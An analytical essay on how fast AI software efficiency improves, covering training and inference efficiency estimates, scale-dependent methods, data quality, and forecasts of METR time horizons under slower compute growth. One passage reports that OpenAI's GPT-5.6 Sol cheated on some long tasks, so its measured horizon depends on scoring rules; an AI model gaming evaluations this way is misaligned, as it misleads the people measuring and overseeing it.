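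Selection bias is a subtler problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, and a regression that can't measure the quality of their methods will overestimate the contribution of data and underestimate that of software. If companies instead use more data to make up for weaker methods, extra data will appear to achieve little, and the estimate of software progress will be too high.

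The usual regression can be heavily biased when data is correlated with the hidden quality of methods. Whitfill simulated a world in which software made data 45% more effective each year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on prediction errors, whereas Epoch AI's fit gave about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of software progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, the rate could be nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. If that applied to the entire 3x, the true rate would be 1.13x a year.

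The estimate of 1.13x a year is probably too low. Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass, since the experiments and Epoch AI's data differ in many other ways. The Rosetta Stone study avoids much of the problem by estimating k from models with the same training methods, and its main result is higher than 3x. At 1.13x a year, efficiency would have less than doubled in the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which is hard to reconcile with how much better the newer model is. Selection bias is a good reason to distrust the precise figures, but it doesn't show that software has barely improved.

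Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress if developers tune their models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks leading developers report in their publications with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Models could still be improving faster at tasks that are easy to test than at other work, which neither set of benchmarks would reveal.

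Most of these estimates miss part of the progress in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The 2024 study covered only the earlier stage, pre-training. Later estimates include some gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about the compute involved for anyone to measure a reliable trend. The few available figures suggest large gains. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models improved results by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic has informally estimated a gain of 3x a year from post-training, but hasn't explained the figure. If pre-training also improved 3x a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9x a year. However, reasoning models use more inference compute for each answer, so some of this gain shifts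 compute from training to inference without reducing the total.

Software progress may also have become faster. The 2024 study's data end in 2023, just before reasoning models appeared. In the Rosetta Stone data, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The test behind this comparison often finds an acceleration where there is none (38% of the time in simulations), and the data don't separate gains from software from gains from compute. Still, METR's measurements of time horizons show a similar change in 2024. The rate could have been 3x for 2012–2023 and higher since then.

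### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

Scher's estimates are high partly because they measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to reproduce an existing capability. Offsetting slower investment growth depends on developing models more capable than any before them, which may not become cheaper as quickly.

Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, and they may know roughly how others achieved it. They can also distil the existing model into a smaller one. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training compute, so the efficiency gain looks larger than it would if they also counted the compute used to train the larger model.

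In the data from Mertens and colleagues, a major developer needed about 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP in January 2023 to train a model that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for lucky guesses. By the end of the data, the smallest model from a major developer to reach that score had taken about 10<sup>21.4</sup> FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. With smaller developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Methods common to all developers improved only 7.5-fold over a similar period.

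At the frontier, by contrast, extra training compute was enough to explain the whole increase in scores. The best model's score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so this calculation relies on an outside estimate, but compute remained the main source of progress when the researchers excluded all models with estimates from that source.

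Progress at the frontier is harder to measure than catching up. To know how much software improved from 2023 to 2025, researchers would need to know how capable a model trained with 2023 methods and 2025 compute would have been, and nobody trained such a model. Ho and his co-authors try to get closer to measuring frontier progress by excluding models known to be distilled from larger ones. Including them changes the main result only from 6x to 5x, although developers often don't say which models they have distilled.

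Catch-up rates therefore shouldn't go into the offset formula, because a company that can match last year's best model for a sixtieth of the cost may still need a much larger training run to surpass it. With catch-up rates of 16x to 60x a year, the formula would imply that software progress needs to become only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast to replace most of the growth in compute.

### Running models is also getting cheaper

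The estimates so far concern training compute, but better software also reduces the inference compute needed for a given level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this by calculating the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed and produced by the lowest price any provider charged for it. The amount of text matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per word and still cost more per answer.

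For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5x to 10x a year. Better software, better chips and competition that reduced profit margins all contributed. To limit the effect of competition, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers can't charge much more than the cost of running them. They then removed the fall in hardware prices, which left a software gain of about 3x a year. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, another analysis that tries to remove both effects, gives 3x to 10x.

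How fast prices fell varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, they fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. New abilities seem to start out expensive and then become cheap quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that the high running costs of reasoning models will probably be temporary for any given capability.

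In the feedback loop, more efficient inference adds research labour. If a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI research assistant, and inference software improves 3x a year, the same chips can run 30,000 equally capable copies a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this to population growth for AI researchers. Catch-up progress is useful here because a small model that matches last year's best research assistant adds research labour even if it learned from a larger model.

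The company might choose a newer model that uses more compute and does better work, instead of running three times as many assistants. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching any given benchmark score fell, but the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Tadepalli also published the newest overall estimate in October 2026. It is about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, and combines the 3x figure for inference with three older estimates of training efficiency, one of them for image recognition. Because it reuses earlier measurements, it adds no evidence about models released in 2026. In Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion, the rate of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty and matters more than all the other inputs combined.

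### What range does the evidence support?

Ho's best guess of 10x a year, given in an essay for Epoch AI, is a judgement based on the earlier studies and an allowance for post-training, and Ho warns that it could change from day to day. The table compares it with the other main estimates. The last column shows how much faster software progress would have to become to offset a fall in training compute growth from 4.5x to 1.4x a year.

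| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Uncertainty | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Non-reasoning models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5x | not given | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training, since 2023 | 6x | 1x–50x | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, single regression | Mostly pre-training, since 2023 | 20x | 7x–40x | 1.4 |
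| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, by judgement | 10x | 2x–50x | 1.5 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x | not comparable |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | not comparable |

The evidence best supports efficiency gains of 3x to 10x a year in training the most capable models. The data support the lower half of this range more directly. The upper half depends more on how much post-training has contributed since 2024, which is probably a lot, though nobody outside the leading companies can measure it well. The rate would be below 2x only if selection bias were close to its worst case, and estimates well above 10x mostly reflect catching up or very uncertain fits.

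Many researchers cautiously assume the low end of this range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, notes the estimate of 6x but uses 3x to calculate the growth of effective compute. 3x is also the cautious choice for judging whether efficiency gains could offset slower investment growth, because it requires efficiency to improve about twice as fast as before, a higher target than 6x would set.

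These rates all come from years in which training compute was growing several-fold, and software might not improve as quickly without that growth.

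## Do efficiency gains depend on growing compute?

Scale-dependent improvements save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, while scale-independent improvements save the same proportion at every size. Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as the old one in a small run, but only a tenth as much in a run a thousand times larger. As developers move to larger runs, the measured efficiency gain rises from 2x to 10x, even if nobody invents anything else. When runs stop growing, the gain from this method stops growing as well.

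If scale-dependent improvements produced much of the past gain in efficiency, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

### Two changes account for most of the measured gain

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that figure by testing individual methods from the period. They replaced one component at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

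| Component | Older version → newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | After each step → before it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67x |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17x |
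| Schedule for the size of each adjustment | Several common schedules | Under 1.05x |

The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Reverting every component except the optimiser to its older version should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.33, probably because the parts of each design work best together.

The researchers also found that the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, brings the total gain to about 76x, which is still about 290 times too small.

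To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 29x at about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. An earlier version of the results, which Epoch AI describes in its essay on software progress, gave 6.3x and 26x.

For each design, they fitted the equation

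prediction error = floor + A × compute<sup>−α</sup>

The floor is the error that no model can avoid, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's. Matching the Transformer's improvement with an LSTM would take 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24 times as much compute. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the later changes to its components helped about equally at every scale.

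The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into model size, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules perform similarly at the scale Kaplan's team studied, but the older one wastes more compute as training runs grow.

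Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352x gain, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7x, and everything else gives 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The earlier version extended the curves to about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and found a total gain of more than 20,000x.

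*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the earlier version to estimate what would have happened without growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the total gain would have been 155x instead of 21,400x. That is half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, and nearly all of it comes from the switch to Transformers.

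The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built with the same methods. The models' efficiency appears to improve 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

### Small experiments, large extrapolations

The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents therefore lead to very large errors in the estimate. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain would be between 485x and 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

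The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and few have tried to do so for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, which left little room to search for better settings. On their curves, the Transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels is 77x, somewhat above the 60x in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

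*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Josephson's team tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter model, and three that help at small scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x. From a survey of earlier research, the team estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of 10x to 50x in large runs. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to methods that need scale. However, the team didn't test the methods at several scales, and judged which ones need scale partly by whether they appear only in large models.

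The LSTM comparison also explains little about recent progress. Estimates of efficiency gains of 6x a year or more since 2023 compare Transformers with other Transformers, and the exponents of old and new Transformers are almost the same. Epoch AI notes that models also improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

Some newer methods may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, reaching 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one and 20x at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts at a task, works poorly in small models because they rarely succeed. But today's largest models are already big enough for it, so a plateau in compute would not remove that gain.

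### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how scale dependence could stop self-improvement. Researchers usually assume that capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Algorithms of quality 100 then need a run of at least 100 units to give their full benefit.

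| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

With compute (T) fixed at 100, doubling algorithm quality (A) from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising A beyond 100, even tenfold, leaves capability at T<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000. If algorithms of quality 200 are already available, doubling compute to 200 quadruples capability.

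In this model, how long efficiency gains could replace compute growth depends on how far algorithms lag behind compute when the slowdown begins. If T is nine times A and algorithms improve 3x a year, capability rises for two years and then stops at a ceiling. If AI raised the pace to 9x a year, capability would reach the same ceiling after one year.

Real algorithms don't have such a hard ceiling. The Transformer was six to eight times as efficient as the LSTM even in very small runs, and most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale. The right model is probably somewhere between the two equations, so only part of a new method's benefit would remain on fixed compute.

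### Better data as an alternative explanation

Much of the efficiency gains may come from better data, which depends less on the size of training runs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the gains that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages, but they now process text heavily, generate some of it with AI models, and pay experts for examples of the tasks they want models to perform.

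Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, suggests why data might matter so much. If software efficiency grew 10x a year, it would have increased about a million-fold between the two releases. The models' designs differ, but according to Epoch AI's essay, those differences probably couldn't explain a gain that large.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. In runs of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, replacing the oldest dataset with the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute. Replacing both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, well below the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

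These results probably understate the importance of algorithms at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that many changes to model design make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes only a 2x to 4x gain since GPT-2 to better data quality. Much of the apparent gain from data came from using it better, for example by training once on a larger dataset instead of repeating a small one many times.

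If compute stopped growing, the value of the data explanation would depend on which kinds of data require a larger model first.

| Source of better data | Needs a larger model first? | Main limit on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering existing text | No | The supply of human text is finite |
| Demonstrations by human experts | No | Cost and the experts' own skill |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Usually | The quality of the larger model |
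| Synthetic examples that a model produces by reasoning for longer | No | Inference compute |
| Practice tasks with automatic checks | No, but the model must solve some of them | Harder to design above human level |

Distillation is the source of efficiency gains that depends most on growth in compute, because it reproduces a larger model's abilities in a smaller one without adding to them. If developers stopped producing better large models, the small models would eventually catch up with the existing ones and the gains from distillation would run out.

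Generating synthetic data doesn't always require a larger teacher model. A model can spend a long time on a problem, and developers can then train it to reach the same answer quickly. The improved model can solve harder problems, and the process can repeat. Reinforcement learning can also produce solutions better than any in the original training data, as long as there is a way to check them.

Data quality may become harder to improve once models surpass human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that much of today's best data comes from skills people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. To improve beyond human level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

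### What counts as algorithmic progress?

"Algorithmic progress" covers changes that a plateau in compute would affect very differently. Steven Byrnes (2026) divides them into five groups in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The first group, changes to the core learning algorithm, includes the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Byrnes thinks the other changes in this group have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The second group is methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify. The third is engineering optimisations that make better use of particular chips. These gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The last is new kinds of training and use, such as reasoning models and models that handle images, which add abilities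 that a single efficiency figure doesn't capture well.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's performance. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisations and 8x from data. The three software factors multiply to 100x, or about 1.9x a year.

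Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers these figures as rough guesses. He relies on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which one critic said leave out dozens of newer methods, including an optimiser called Muon that may give another 2x gain. Gundlach answered that most of these methods appeared after the study period ended in 2023. The core algorithm may therefore have improved faster since 2023 than Byrnes's figure suggests.

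### Would researchers look for different methods?

Past methods may have depended on scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs while they could afford larger ones. If compute stopped growing, developers would look for methods suited to the compute they had, a response economists call directed technical change. Academic researchers with small budgets already do this to some extent.

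The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives some idea of what such a search can find. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. They all use the same data and eight chips, so they can't benefit from larger runs or better data. Gundlach estimates that their methods amount to efficiency gains of about 1.6x a year since 2019. The gains look similar in a model twelve times as large, although some of the methods probably work only for small models.

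DeepSeek is an example closer to the frontier. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, but Josephson notes that the most valuable of those methods work best at large scale.

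There is good reason to doubt that redirecting research would recover everything. A method that saved compute at every scale would also be valuable to a developer with a growing budget, so companies have already had strong incentives to look for one. Epoch AI's essay concludes that big improvements of this kind are probably hard to find, but leaves open the possibility that a very large number of capable AI researchers might find them.

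However, a plateau today would begin at around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, compared with 10<sup>18</sup> in the experiments. Researchers have had little time to explore what works at the larger scale. Forethought argues that each increase in compute makes some previously useless methods useful, so there could be many left to find even after compute stopped growing.

### How much would survive a plateau?

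The best available evidence comes from measuring software progress in small models, where growth in compute can't inflate the result. The last column compares each rate with 3x a year on a logarithmic scale.

| Evidence | Software progress per year | Share of a 3x rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipe and data together | 1.57x | 41% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, earlier version, at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 1.58x | 42% |
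| NanoGPT speedrun, same data throughout | 1.61x | 43% |
| Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat | 1.9x | 60% |
| NanoGPT speedrun plus Gundlach's allowance for data | 2.2x | 72% |

About half of past software progress would plausibly have continued without growth in training compute, with a reasonable range of 40% to 70%. Forethought also suggests, as a rough possibility, that progress might be half as fast. The figures partly measure the same thing and come from models far smaller than today's best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also provide almost no evidence about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024.

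This increases how much AI would have to speed up software progress. Suppose compute growth falls from 4.5x to 1.4x a year, as in the earlier illustration. On a logarithmic scale, compute then grows 22% as fast as before, and scale-dependent gains also slow to 22% of their previous rate. The table shows how fast software would then improve, and how much AI would have to speed it up to keep effective compute growing at its old rate.

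| Share of software progress that doesn't depend on scale | Rate after slowdown, if 3x before | Speed-up needed | Rate after slowdown, if 10x before | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0x | 2.1 | 10x | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.4x | 2.6 | 6.4x | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.0x | 3.4 | 4.1x | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.6x | 4.9 | 2.6x | 3.6 |

If half of software progress depends on scale, software progress would slow from 3x to about 2x a year just as AI needed to raise it to 9.6x. AI would have to speed up software progress by a factor of 3.4 instead of about 2.

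## How much would progress slow if compute grew more slowly?

If software progress depends only on how much compute researchers have for experiments, AI capabilities improve in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the pace of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives this result and uses it to forecast when AI will reach future milestones. The forecast excludes self-improvement, meaning any help that AI systems give researchers.

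It measures progress with METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes at a given success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working.

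### Why progress would slow in proportion

The derivation starts from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is software efficiency A times training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is that software efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ sets how much research speeds up with extra experiment compute, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

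Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If software falls behind, this fraction rises and software progress speeds up. If software gets ahead, the fraction falls and progress slows. Growth settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

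At recent rates of compute growth, this adjustment takes months rather than years. The ratio λ/β, often written r, measures the returns to software research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

If developers keep splitting their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. The time horizon then follows

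growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5x to 2.1x a year, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. The paper's estimate of ε is 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If effective compute grew 13.5x a year, as in the earlier illustration, the horizon would grow 3.3x a year and double about every seven months. That is close to the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) finds for the period since 2019.

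### The check on Llama and Qwen models

If ε is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

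A single slope for both model families explained 91% of the variation within them, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which wastes compute at the largest size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%, but some levelling off remained, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

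The check supports a steady relationship between compute and the horizon when methods stay fixed, but it provides no evidence for the other half of the argument, that methods would improve more slowly if growth in experiment compute slowed.

Equal increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend across that range could partly be luck.

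### What changes when researchers count

In the model, compute is the only input to research, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. It also rules out AI research labour offsetting slower compute growth, so the model is a poor guide to whether that could happen. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker present their result as valid only while compute is the real constraint.

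An appendix adds human labour L, so the input to research becomes E<sup>0.33</sup> × L<sup>0.67</sup>. The exponents come from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which also put λ/β at about 0.95. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. If staff keeps growing at that rate while compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff was growing slowly to begin with. If a fall in investment also slowed hiring, the drop would be closer to 50%.

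The table applies these versions to the earlier illustration, in which compute growth falls from 4.5x to 1.4x a year. The first two rows use 3x a year as the rate of software progress before the slowdown.

| What happens to software progress | Pace of overall progress, compared with before | Doubling time of the horizon, if seven months before |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at its old rate | 55% | 13 months |
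| Half of it depends on the scale of training | 39% | 18 months |
| Depends on experiment compute and on staff, who keep growing 1.6x a year | 33% | 21 months |
| Depends only on experiment compute | 22% | 31 months |

Progress continues in every row, but the first and last rows differ greatly. Adding AI systems to the labour term could change the result much more than adding staff does. With the same exponents, research labour would have to grow about 18x a year, instead of 1.6x, to keep the horizon on its old path. No company could hire that fast, but AI labour could conceivably grow at that rate. The calculation assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments, which many researchers dispute.

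### The forecast

To estimate when compute growth might slow, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. On these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

With the slowdown, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028. If progress falls to a quarter of its old pace, a milestone that was one year away takes four years, and one that was three years away takes 12.

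The delays grow if extra compute becomes less useful as models get larger, which the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data might indicate. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

### What has happened since

The forecast's dates are already outdated because time horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling trend. In METR's January 2026 revision, which used more and longer tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The revision's estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 5.3 hours. Doubling every seven months from there, the best models would have reached about 17 hours by late 2026.

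METR published its latest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows 10x a year. Reaching tasks that take a working month requires about two more doublings. Models would get there in 2027 at the current pace, and by early 2028 even at the earlier, slower pace, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections has had much effect.

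Faster growth in compute doesn't appear to explain this. In the data behind the forecast, OpenAI's R&D compute grew about as fast as the time horizon, at roughly 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, puts growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic, and growth in total AI computing capacity at 2.6x over the past year. Customers also use a rising share of compute, so compute for research has grown more slowly than the total. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* puts inference at about half or more of OpenAI's current compute spending.

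The horizon now doubles almost twice as often as before, while compute grows at about its earlier rate. This breaks the steady relationship between the two that the forecast relies on, and there are several possible reasons.

One is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend very little compute on it, so they could increase it many times over without a much larger budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, the old proportion between compute and progress may return, though the latest doubling time shows no sign of this yet.

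The model excludes another possibility, that AI itself speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The philosopher Toby Ord partly disagrees, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. He attributes some of the rise to one unusually large training run and puts the remaining speed-up at about 1.4 times, which would still be more than the proportional model allows.

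The measurements may also overstate progress. METR had warned that its earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The growth rate matters more here and is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

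A more serious concern is that the acceleration might not extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so use reinforcement learning easily. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the METR trend with OpenAI's records of its own research work. In that work, the length of task that models could handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies.

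The strict form of the model, in which only compute sets the pace, now looks wrong for software tasks. But compute growth has not yet fallen sharply, so 2026 offers no direct test of a slowdown. If compute growth fell from 4.5x to 1.4x a year now, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to between 6.5 and 16 months across the four cases in the table. Even in the slowest case, progress would not be much slower than half the pace of the seven-month trend.

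### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern.

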